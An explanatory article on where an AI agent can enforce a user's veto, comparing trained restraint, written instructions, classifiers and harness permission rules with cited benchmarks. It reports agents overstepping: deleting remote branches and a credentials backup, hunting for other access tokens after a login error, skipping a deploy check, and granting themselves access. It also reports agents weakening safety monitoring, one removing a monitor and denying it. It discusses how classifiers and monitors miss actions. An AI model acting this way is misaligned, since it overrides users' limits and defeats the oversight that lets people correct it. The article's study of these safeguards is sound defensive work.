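# Where an AI agent should hold a user's "no": model weights, prompts or tool permissions

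## What a user's veto is and where an agent can hold it

An AI agent is a language model inside software that gives it tools to run commands, edit files, send email or browse the web. It works through a task by using these tools one after another. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programmers, and other agents handle inboxes, bookings and purchases. People who give work to an agent usually want to rule out some actions. A veto is a user's refusal of an action. It can be a standing ban, a demand that the agent ask first, a "no" to one proposal, an order to stop, or the withdrawal of an earlier permission.

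A user's veto can be upheld in several places. Training can incline a model to respect refusals by setting its weights, the numbers that determine how it tends to behave in every conversation. The veto can also be stated in the text the model reads, or enforced by the harness, the ordinary software around the model, which can block an action whatever the model requests. Some mechanisms fall between these: approval prompts, which put an action to the user, and permission classifiers, separate models that allow or block actions in the user's place.

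Agents need such limits even when nobody intends harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may take more initiative than the user would approve, misjudge how far an action reaches, follow instructions that someone has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own. Many of the company's examples are overeager actions, which the agent takes to help with a legitimate task but without the user's authorisation. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server.

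### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop, and a user's "no" can act at several points in it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) and *How the agent loop works* (Anthropic) describe nearly the same loop for OpenAI's and Anthropic's products.

1. The harness assembles a text. It joins the system prompt (the developer's instructions), descriptions of the available tools, any project files of instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. Codex gives each item a role that indicates its weight, from system at the top through developer and user down to assistant. A written veto can influence the model only if it is somewhere in this text.
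2. The model reads the text and responds. It produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, a structured request such as running a command. If the model leaves the forbidden action out, the veto has already worked.
3. The harness checks the tool call. So far the action exists only as text, and the harness can still refuse it, send it to a classifier or put it to the user.
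4. The harness runs the tool call. The operating system or a remote service may yet turn the action away, and the user may interrupt it.
5. The harness adds the result to the text and the model reads again. After a refusal, the result is a rejection message. Anthropic reports that Claude then typically tries a different approach or tells the user that it could not proceed.

Anthropic illustrates the loop with a request to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits the code, runs the tests again and reports success. That takes five tool calls, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn. Any of those calls might break a veto, often when nobody is watching.

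Codex sends the whole conversation each time it calls the model. When the conversation nears the limit of the context window, the most text the model can read at once, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. This is called compaction, and the summary can omit a user's veto.

Some breaches are harder to repair than others. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so a user can undo the edit. But according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, these checkpoints do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments, so a veto on a remote action has to take effect before the agent acts.

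### Five kinds of veto

| Kind of veto | Everyday example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing ban | "Never write to my landlord." | The user lifts it |
| Ask first | "Check with me before you buy anything." | Each answer settles one purchase; the demand stays |
| Refusal of one action | The agent proposes to delete a folder of old photos and the user answers "no". | The proposal lapses |
| Stop | "Stop!", while the agent is halfway through tidying an inbox. | The user sets it to work again |
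| Withdrawal of permission | "You can't use my card any more", after a month in which the agent paid for groceries. | The user grants permission again |

A standing ban has to last for months and apply to situations the user never pictured. An order to stop has to reach the agent within seconds, perhaps in the middle of a tool call. A "no" to one action is easy to enforce, but its scope is unclear, because a user who stops an agent from deleting one folder of photos may or may not mind losing the next.

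Withdrawing permission is awkward because an earlier "yes" may still be stored elsewhere. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, approving a command with "don't ask again" creates a permission rule, which the harness checks before running a tool call. The rule carries over to future sessions in the same project. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions, the harness normally applies such a rule before the classifier sees the call. If the user later forbids the command in conversation, the harness may therefore still allow it under the saved rule.

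### One veto in five places

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent, "don't push until I review". A push sends changes recorded on the programmer's own machine by Git, a version-tracking program, to a shared repository, where colleagues see them and automated systems may use them. The example comes from Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, and it is a realistic test because auto mode allows ordinary pushes to the working repository by default. The instruction combines two kinds of veto, a temporary ban and a required checkpoint, and the user has to say when the review is done. Anthropic states in its documentation of permission modes that Claude's own judgement that the condition is met does not lift the boundary.

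The agent could hold this veto in any of five places.

- In the weights, training would have made the model one that keeps to requests of this sort, though the weights would contain nothing about this user or this repository.
- In a prompt, the sentence would stay in the conversation or a project file, and the model would read it before each step.
- In a permission classifier, a second model would read the sentence alongside each proposed command and block those that push.
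- In a permission rule, the harness would compare each command with an entry for pushes and refuse it or ask the user.
- In a credential that cannot push, the agent's login key would let it read the repository and nothing more, so the server would reject any push made with that key.

Such credentials are common. GitHub, which hosts code repositories, issues deploy keys that each open a single repository. New keys are read-only by default (GitHub's *Read-only deploy keys*), and the owner must select an option to let a key write (GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*). Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a finer-grained control for Claude Code on the web. The real Git credentials stay outside the agent's sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs, and a separate service checks each push and allows it only to the branch named in the session's configuration.

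The places also differ in how much of the sentence they can express. A model can interpret "until I review", but a key or a deny rule can only forbid pushing altogether, so the user has to change it after the review.

### Attempts and breaches

Two separate things must happen before the agent pushes too early. The model has to request the push, and everything after the model has to let it through. Hence:

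**breach rate = attempt rate × share of attempts not stopped**

In an invented example, the model tries to push early in 100 of 1,000 runs where doing so would help finish the task, an attempt rate of 10 percent. The harness stops 90 of these attempts and misses 10, so the breach rate is 10% × 10% = 1%. A clearer instruction that halves the attempts would lower the breach rate to 0.5 percent, while a better check that misses 2 attempts in 100 would lower it to 0.2 percent. Without a check, the breach rate would be 10 percent. It would be zero if the agent's credential did not allow pushing and the agent could not access another one.

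Weights and prompts affect how often an agent attempts a forbidden action. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring this rate alone, because each of its office tasks left some route to the forbidden action open. Across 12 open models, agents broke the user's stated rule in 4.7 percent of runs, and in 8.5 percent when the harness added pressure to finish. When the same rule appeared in an internal document instead, they broke it in 32.2 and 43.6 percent of runs, respectively.

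The same wording can also affect models with different weights differently. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) gave three models coding tasks that required changing a write-protected file. When a project file explicitly prohibited getting around the protection, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 continued.

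The harness mainly affects the share of attempts that go unstopped. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models in four agent products and counted only actions that changed something or read sensitive data, so its figures are breach rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 percent of runs in one product and 27.7 percent in another. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The gap can't be attributed to blocking alone, because the products also give the model different instructions, and wording alone can have a large effect. In Claude Code, the rate rose from 0.0 to 17.1 percent on otherwise identical tasks when the passage stating what the user had agreed to was removed.

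An agent is more likely to get past a check if it can retry. If a check stops 90 percent of pushes and the agent makes three independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. To limit this, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user in an interactive session after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

### Why the two factors may be correlated

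The formula is exact only if the share of attempts not stopped is calculated from attempts the model actually makes. A developer who measures the check separately, on staged attempts, can get a result that is much too favorable.

In another invented example, the veto is clear in 800 of 1,000 runs. The model tries to push in 5 percent of these, and the classifier misses 5 percent of the pushes. In the other 200 runs, the user has written "looks fine" on half of the changes, and it is hard to tell whether that was the review. The model tries to push in 40 percent of these runs, and the classifier misses half of the pushes. Across all 1,000 runs there are 120 attempts and 42 breaches, a breach rate of 4.2 percent. A tester who staged one push in each of the 1,000 situations would find that the classifier missed 14 percent. Multiplying that by the 12 percent attempt rate gives a predicted breach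 rate of 1.7 percent, less than half the true rate.

Something like this probably happens whenever one model checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a weaker positive correlation, 0.25, between the errors of models that judged the same claims. Neither experiment involved tool calls. In a small but more relevant test by Anthropic, the company's classifier let through 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the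 danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. An overeager agent can make the same mistake. The agent and the classifier also read the same project instructions, so a badly worded line can mislead both.

Enforcement can also change what an agent attempts. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a small study of agents that rebuild software, the agent never tried a forbidden write while a blocking script was active, but it broke the rule when the script was not working. The researchers saw the script stop a write only after they ordered an agent to attempt one. A harness can have this effect by telling the model about its limits, as Codex does when it describes its sandbox in the prompt.

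### Six tests for any location

Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce permission systems to two questions: what the agent can access and when it must ask. Comparing tool permissions with weights and prompts requires six questions.

An agent often has several routes to one result, and a veto on one may not cover the others. The University of Vermont notes in its guidance on Claude Code that the built-in file tools and shell commands reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Codex's sandbox likewise applies to its own shell tool, while third-party tools have to enforce their own restrictions. In the running example, a veto on pushing might not block a push from inside a script.

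A veto stated in conversation may last only until the next compaction, while a rule in a settings file lasts until someone removes it.

An agent may argue itself out of obeying a user's veto. Lee and colleagues sampled runs in which agents under pressure broke a rule from a document, and found that in 89 percent of them the agent had first written the rule down in its reasoning. Across all the violations they sampled, the most common justification was the user's own goal. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its classifier so that the agent's arguments cannot influence the classifier's decision. A deny rule is not open to argument, because neither the classifier nor the user's apparent intent overrides it.

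One programmer may forbid a push that another makes routinely, but everyone who uses a given model shares its weights, whereas settings can apply to a single developer or a whole organisation.

Where an agent holds a veto affects whether the user can inspect and withdraw it. Claude Code lists every permission rule with the file it comes from, and a change to a rule takes effect from the next tool call. If the veto is in a model's weights, nobody can read them to find the rule about pushing code.

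Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Approval prompts need less preparation but use up the user's attention, and Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of them.

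## Respect for refusals trained into the model

Training can give a model a general tendency to notice a refusal, apply it to actions the user did not name, and stop when it is unclear whether the user has agreed. This tendency can make the model less likely to attempt unwanted actions in every conversation, including those in which the user never thought to forbid anything. The weights cannot contain one programmer's specific instruction, such as "don't push until I review".

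### How restraint gets into the weights

Developers first describe in writing the behaviour they want, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude models. Such a document changes the weights only through training, which typically has two stages.

In the first stage, the developer shows the model example conversations in which an assistant behaves as the description asks. Training adjusts the weights to make each good response more probable, given the text before it. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains many pairs of good and bad responses that show what such an example might look like. In one pair, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of old promotional emails. In the good response, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead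 of deleting them. In the bad one, it agrees and starts deleting. After enough such examples, a model should take similar care with things no example mentioned, such as photos or database records.

Easy examples may not teach much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the October 2026 edition of the spec with the previous one and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. For vetoes, the difficult cases are those with some evidence of consent, such as a "looks fine" that may or may not have been the promised review.

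The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader rewards only finished tasks, the model learns to get past obstacles, including a user's refusal. To teach restraint, the developer has to deduct points for overstepping and give some credit for stopping to ask.

A simplified calculation shows how delicate this is. Suppose that finishing a task earns 1 point and stopping to ask earns *a* points. An unauthorised action costs *P* points if the grader catches it, which happens with probability *d*. If the probability that the user has authorised the action is *p*, going ahead earns 1 − (1 − *p*)*dP* points on average. Training then favours going ahead whenever

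**p > 1 − (1 − a) / (dP)**

With invented values of *a* = 0.3, *d* = 0.8 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 12.5 percent, so the model learns to act on very weak evidence of consent. Raising the penalty to 5 points moves the threshold to 82.5 percent. If the developer also raises the credit for asking to 0.9, the threshold becomes 97.5 percent and the model asks about almost everything. Tuning the rewards reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a model that is better at judging *p*, and therefore what the user wants.

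The result also depends on what the grader can observe. Qu and colleagues had to record two streams of activity in their test of overeager agents, because edits made with an agent's built-in file tools never pass through the shell, where commands run. A grader that monitored only the shell would leave *d* at zero for those edits, and training would reward the agent for overstepping with those tools.

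### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, and OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as the core of the Spec and extends it to vague instructions, where an agent has to fill in details while controlling its effects on the world. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 edition leaves the ranking fundamentally unchanged. The ranking applies to the programmer's instruction about pushing code as follows.

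| Level | Source of the instruction | Effect on "don't push until I review" |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Overrides the veto if they conflict |
| System | OpenAI's messages to the model | Overrides the veto if they conflict |
| Developer | The company that built the application | Overrides the veto if they conflict |
| User | The programmer | The veto belongs here, and a later message from the programmer can replace it |
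| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | Gives way to the veto |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, the model's own messages | Cannot lift the veto unless someone with authority has delegated that power |

A web page or the agent's own earlier reasoning therefore cannot lift the ban, but the application's developer can, and the programmer might do so by accident. If the programmer later writes "get this live by noon", the model has to decide whether that message replaces the ban. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the model to assume that the earlier context still matters, if that is plausible.

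The October 2025 edition also has a section on the agent's "scope of autonomy". Before a complex task, the agent and the user should share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes a $4,000 budget, a 24-hour deadline and using the user's saved travel account, and asks the user to confirm. Once they agree, the agent must stay within the scope even when an action outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If it can't do the task within those limits, it has to say so and ask to widen the scope.

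OpenAI also warned against asking users for confirmation too often. Users who must confirm trivial actions could get used to approving everything, which would make the important confirmations worthless.

OpenAI's examples of side effects include purchases, sent emails, deleted files and wider access to data. The agent should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, especially those it can reverse without the user's help. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run, and it should record what it did and how to undo it. If the user's goals are unclear, it should choose the course that risks the least irreversible harm if it has misunderstood them. If two root rules conflict, it should do nothing.

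The same edition sets three rules about stopping. Every scope must have a shutdown timer, and when it runs out, the agent stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. An agent that delegates work must make sure its sub-agents (agents it starts for part of the task) also obey requests to stop. And the model may not pursue self-preservation, evading shutdown or collecting credentials as goals of its own.

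OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised edition on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's reasoning is that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The first of the edition's five values is faithfulness to human intent, which means grasping what people want instead of following their instructions word for word (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

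An agent that looks for the intent behind "don't push until I review" is less likely to exploit a loophole, such as starting a script that pushes, but it could also conclude that the programmer mainly wants the bug fixed tonight and would surely approve. The new edition addresses both problems. Mowshowitz reports that it adds a note telling the model not to get around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. The model may raise considerations that could change the user's mind, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made".

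A new section requires the model to support oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down, and to keep its actions easy to follow. OpenAI also moved the principle on side effects from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but relays an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that the change makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

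### Anthropic's preference for judgement

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic, by contrast, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does want Claude to follow. Ideally, Claude would understand its situation well enough to construct any such rule itself, and to find the best action in situations the rule was not written for. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents moving further apart, with OpenAI's based on principles of action and Anthropic's on character.

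The case for relying on an agent's judgement is strong when the user never stated the refusal, because no list of rules would tell the agent that an odd-looking file in a folder is the only copy of something valuable. Judgement is riskier when the user did state the refusal, because an agent that weighs each case on its merits can find reasons for an exception. An agent bound by a strict rule follows it even when the user would have waived it, but the user can at least predict what will happen. OpenAI and Anthropic differ in emphasis, since OpenAI now asks for more judgement and Anthropic retains some rules.

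### Testing a model's restraint

A useful test gives the model a tempting but forbidden action and an acceptable way to finish the task, then records what the model does. In one scenario from the benchmark by Qu and colleagues, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks like junk but is the only backup of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent deletes the two junk files and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products the researchers tested destroyed the backup.

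Because some scenarios of this kind don't distinguish careful agents from careless ones, Qu and colleagues tested each candidate with a cautious, a moderate and an overeager scripted agent. They kept a scenario only if each bolder script triggered all the violations of the one before it, and the overeager script triggered more than the cautious one. It also had to be possible to complete the task without any violation. The benchmark has 500 scenarios, which they used for about 7,500 runs.

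The wording of the test matters as much as its traps. In the experiment with Claude Code, stating what the user had consented to reduced the violation rate to zero. A developer who includes such a statement in every test will learn how well the model follows instructions, but little about what it does without them.

AI companies publish many of their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals and promises to be open about the differences, for example in these cards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic documented the tendency to take initiative that the user did not intend. Anthropic's internal incident log has similar cases. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to run migrations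 that would have restructured a live database.

Scores from such tests are estimated rates, with wide margins of error when the tests are small. If a new model takes no destructive action in 300 runs, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 1 percent, by the rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of runs. At a rate of 1 percent per task, an agent has an 87 percent chance of taking at least one destructive action in 200 independent tasks.

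Comparisons between versions need similar caution. If an old model oversteps in 12 of 300 runs and its successor in 6, the apparent halving could be chance, because two models with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about 15 percent of the time. A developer who wants to show a real improvement at such low rates needs far more runs, or scenarios that provoke more violations.

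Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. OpenAI has tried to address this in both editions of its Model Spec, under which the model should treat its side effects as real, even in what looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. One reason OpenAI gave in the 2025 edition is that consistent behaviour across training, testing and real use lets developers measure safety properly. The instruction helps only if training has made the model follow it, so a test score still depends partly on the disposition the test was meant to measure.

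### Refusals nobody stated

Users rarely list everything that is off limits. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder wouldn't think to add "and don't destroy our only credentials". The consequences can be serious. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an agent made by Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. A permission rule protects only what its author foresaw, but trained caution has a chance of covering the rest.

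A trained norm can also cover many routes to the same result. If a model has learned not to publish a colleague's unfinished work, it can apply that norm to a Git command, a script, a file-sharing site or an email attachment, whereas a harness needs a separate check for each.

Trained norms also persist when the model's context changes. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that compaction raised violations of local rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of safety norms that models tend to respect without being told rose by only 6.

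The benefit is perhaps clearest after something has blocked the agent. Anthropic's log includes an agent that met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another case, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skipped the check. Both agents were trying to finish the user's task, but they didn't understand that a barrier may be there for a reason.

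Claude Code's auto mode depends on that understanding. When its classifier blocks an action, the harness sends Claude an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith by looking for a safer method instead of working around the block. An agent that complies can continue with the rest of the work, and a mistaken block adds only one retry. Without this disposition, the agent would respond to each block by looking for a way around it. As a safeguard beyond good faith, auto mode ends the process if the blocks keep coming and nobody is available to answer.

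### Where trained restraint fails

Training may teach a model that publishing code before a review is bad practice, but it can't teach the model an individual user's rules, such as that this programmer wants a review today or that the agent must never message a landlord.

Agents misjudge what a user has agreed to, often because the user said something close to it. When one user told an agent to "cancel my job", it searched a computing cluster for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. Auto mode's classifier may also mistake "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) for consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. It may also treat one earlier approval as permission for later actions.

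That classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its errors are evidence about trained judgement as well as about classifiers. Anthropic tried to correct them by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This suggests that the errors are not simply due to a missing instruction, though Anthropic's test was small.

OpenAI has had this problem too. According to an October 2026 ABC News report, the company disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Constantin adds that one agent removed a monitor and then denied it.

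Respect for the user's wishes can fail when an agent delegates work to a sub-agent. In Claude Code, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the sub-agent's conversation. If the main agent has misunderstood what it was authorised to do, an obedient sub-agent will carry out the mistake because the task looks fully authorised. OpenAI's requirement that sub-agents inherit the same scope would address this if the main agent passes the scope on.

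**Changes between models.** A new model may not treat a user's refusal the same way as the old one. Qu and colleagues found gaps of up to 15.9 percentage points between models in the same product. A successor from the same company may be more careful on average and still get a case wrong that its predecessor got right, because training adjusts behaviour broadly and does not preserve each correct decision.

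Penalties for overstepping can teach a model to ask the user even when the answer is obvious. Developers also have to measure unnecessary questions and unfinished tasks, because an agent that refuses to touch anything gets a perfect score if they measure only the rate of destructive actions. In the folder scenario, the careful agent still has to delete the two junk files.

A company may fine-tune a released model, for example to make it better at the company's own kind of programming. This changes the weights that also hold the model's trained respect for refusals, and no weights are reserved for it. If the new examples reward finishing quickly and contain no user refusals, they can weaken that respect even though nobody intended it.

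### Changing a trained veto

The company that trains a model decides what goes into its weights. Anyone with the weights of an open model can also retrain it, and some providers let customers fine-tune closed models. An ordinary user can complain or switch models. They can also override some defaults in conversation, but this changes the text the model reads, not its weights.

OpenAI can revise its Model Spec faster than it can train models to follow the changes. *Model Release Notes* (2026) records a revision on August 18, 2026, and the reorganised edition followed ten weeks later. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. It said the same of the October 2026 edition, and added that it was testing new training methods to teach the values in it.

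A model in daily use may therefore have learned from an older text than the one on OpenAI's website. GPT-5.6 Sol began to reach ChatGPT users on July 9, 2026, almost six weeks before the August revision. Under the 2025 edition, a model should pursue only goals that follow from the version on which OpenAI trained it, and ignore earlier and later ones. This prevents someone from changing a model's behaviour by showing it an alleged new edition, but it also means that a better published rule about consent has no effect on models already in service.

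Every retrained model needs new tests, including tests of behaviour that the developer did not set out to change. A stronger penalty for deleting files, for example, might lead the model to ask needless questions about saving them. The tests also have to cover the products in which people will use the model, since the same model can overstep far more often in one harness than in another. Running the 500 scenarios from Qu and colleagues once in each of four products takes 2,000 runs per candidate model, and narrowing the margin of error would take repeated runs.

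This burden is a reason to train a general respect for limits into the model and keep the limits themselves somewhere easier to edit. Moving the principle on side effects to user level fits that approach, because a user who finds an agent too cautious can now explicitly relax the default without waiting for a new model. For individual tasks, the 2025 edition already went further by recommending that each agreed scope be recorded in a partly structured form, with fields for permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost, so that the platform can check and enforce it.

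Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, have a version of this division. According to the company's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users set their own preferences through Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

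## Vetoes written in system prompts, project files and chat

A programmer who types "don't push until I review" adds a sentence to the text that the model reads before each step. The sentence takes effect at once and can express what this person wants today, which training cannot do. But the harness passes the sentence to the model without enforcing it, so whether the agent pushes depends on how the model weighs it against everything else in the context window.

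### How a sentence restrains an agent

A language model writes its response one small piece at a time, and the text so far determines how probable each next piece is. A written veto works by making the forbidden tool call less probable. Other text, such as a plan that ends with "push" or a message about a deadline, can make the call more probable again.

In an invented example, an agent with no veto would push early in half of all runs, which is odds of 1 to 1. Adding a veto divides the odds by 99, which lowers the probability to 1 percent. A deadline then multiplies the odds by 10, which raises the probability to about 9 percent even though the wording of the veto hasn't changed. Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it helps in reading experimental results. In the office tasks that Lee and colleagues used, pressure to finish almost doubled the odds that an agent would break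 the user's rule, and moving the rule from the user's message to an internal document multiplied them by nearly ten.

The model repeats this weighing at every step, so it can override a veto it has already respected many times. The veto may even weaken over a long session. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of the files that describe a project to a coding agent, cites work by McMillan in which agents followed instructions less closely as the session went on.

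### Four places to write a veto

| Channel | Who usually writes it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator, meaning the company that builds a product on the model | Every session, for everyone who uses the product |
| Project file | Whoever maintains the project | Until someone edits the file |
| Memory | The user, or the agent on the user's behalf | Across sessions, until someone deletes the note |
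| Chat message | The user | The rest of the conversation, unless compaction drops it |

Project files usually have names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The harness looks for them when a session starts. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that their contents then stay in the prompt throughout the agent's loop. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* reports that a census of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories found instructions for agents in 26.3 percent of them.

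A ban in a project file can influence the model only if the harness loads that file. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, describes several ways of loading such files. Codex joins all the AGENTS.md files from the top of the project down to the folder in which it is working. The most specific file comes last, but has no other precedence. OpenCode picks the first file name it finds and adds files from subfolders only when the agent reads something there. Hermes scans each file for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any, which would also remove any veto in it.

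By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md, the file for a programmer's private preferences. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) points out that someone who creates a private file to add one preference can therefore switch off every ban in AGENTS.md without any warning. A setting makes Claude Code read both kinds of file. The handbook also notes that instructions in a subfolder load only when Claude reads or changes a file there, so a ban on pushing code belongs in the project's top folder.

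### When the operator and the user disagree

Developers train models to rank these texts when they conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the order researchers commonly use: system prompt, user, conversation history, tool results. The rank of project files and memory depends on how the harness labels them.

Most user vetoes do not conflict with anything the operator wants. If a shop forbids its assistant to discuss competitors' products and a customer forbids it to buy anything, the assistant can obey both. A conflict arises when the operator requires what the user forbids, as when a coding product's system prompt contains the line "push after every completed task" and the programmer asks the agent to wait for a review before pushing.

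Under the chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec, the operator's instruction outranks the programmer's. OpenAI asks the model to follow both the letter and the spirit of the higher instruction, and the spirit may allow a delay. An operator who wants regular pushes might not mind a short wait, so the agent can leave the work unpushed and tell the programmer about the conflict. Anthropic's constitution has similar rules. An operator can restrict or expand users' ability to change Claude's behaviour, but cannot give them more authority than the operator has.

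The user may never learn why a veto failed. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which model companies, operators and users each write instructions without seeing all of the others'. Preferences that a user saves for every conversation rank lowest, and higher-ranking instructions routinely constrain them.

### How well models keep the order

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. On average, the models followed the system prompt over a user's conflicting request in 84.6 percent of cases, and the user's task over an instruction planted in a tool result in 69.6 percent. The models' overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction, GPT-5.4 resisted 97.2 percent, and DeepSeek V3.1 resisted 33.7 percent.

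Models obeyed broader tool bans less often. They respected a ban on one named tool in 89.5 percent of cases, a ban on all tools except those listed in 70.4 percent, and a ban on every tool in 53.2 percent. Perhaps a total ban is harder to keep because it leaves the model no tool to help with. Average compliance on 99 matched cases rose from 78.3 to 93.2 percent when the system prompt also contained clauses rejecting attempts to override the rule.

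High scores also have a downside for users, because a model that reliably puts the system prompt first should be more likely to drop a user's veto when the operator's instructions contradict it. The benchmark does not include this case.

Some open models reverse the official order. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight open models by placing two opposing instructions in different channels, then putting both in the user's message for comparison. Three models gave an instruction more weight when it came from the system prompt. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B gave it less, so moving a veto into their system prompt might weaken it.

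Models seem to give project files about as much weight as chat messages. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with nine older models and four pairs of conflicting rules, in which system prompts, project files and user messages tied exactly. Descriptions of tools and skills (reusable sets of instructions) ranked lower. A programmer whose latest message seems to contradict a ban in CLAUDE.md therefore can't be sure which one the model will follow.

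Training may contribute to these failures. Developers often use a second model to judge which of two answers is better. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that such judges tend to pick an answer that follows the user and breaks the system prompt, and that on one set of conflicts most did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who used them as graders in reinforcement learning would reward the model for following the user over the system prompt.

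Models also break written rules when no other instruction contradicts them. In the main part of their benchmark, Huang and colleagues gave 12 models coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. Each model followed between 72.1 and 85.9 percent of the rules that the researchers could score. Every model did worse on rules that opposed its usual behaviour, by 5.8 percentage points on average. Vetoes are often of this kind, because people mostly forbid things an agent might otherwise do. The percentages are rough, because an AI judge helped decide most verdicts, and in an earlier check it agreed with human reviewers only 69 percent of the time.

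### The same prohibitions as text and as a check

Some agents can edit their own settings, including those meant to limit them. On a platform called Dispach, one agent could not save a file its user wanted because the home folder was off limits. The agent gave itself access and saved the file there.

After this incident, *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) compared ways of protecting six such settings, including where the agent may write, who may send it messages and which network address it listens on. One system prompt named the six forbidden settings, another described the six forbidden effects, and a third did both. The researchers also added a check to the tool that saves settings, so that it refused any forbidden change.

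Six of the 18 test requests were direct, meaning the user named the forbidden change. Another six were indirect, meaning the user described a goal and changing a protected setting was the shortest way to achieve it. For example, one user wanted to connect to the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. The remaining six asked for legitimate changes, which the agent was supposed to make. All the requests gave the agent permission to change its settings.

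With no protection, GPT-5.6 Luna saved a forbidden change in 25 of 72 cases. The table breaks down these cases and shows the results for each defence.

| Defence | Indirect requests: forbidden changes saved | Direct requests: forbidden changes saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Check when saving | 0 of 36 (3 attempts) | 0 of 36 (23 attempts) |

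Each prompt worked only on requests that resembled its own wording. For example, one protected setting determines where the agent finds the token that callers must present. The prompt named this setting and forbade changing it, but when a user described the goal without naming the setting, the model changed it in all six tries. Hossain and Mahmud conclude that the model compares a prohibition with the request rather than with the effect of the action. When both wordings were combined, 4 of 36 requests still led to a forbidden change, compared with 12 of 36 without a prompt in the same run.

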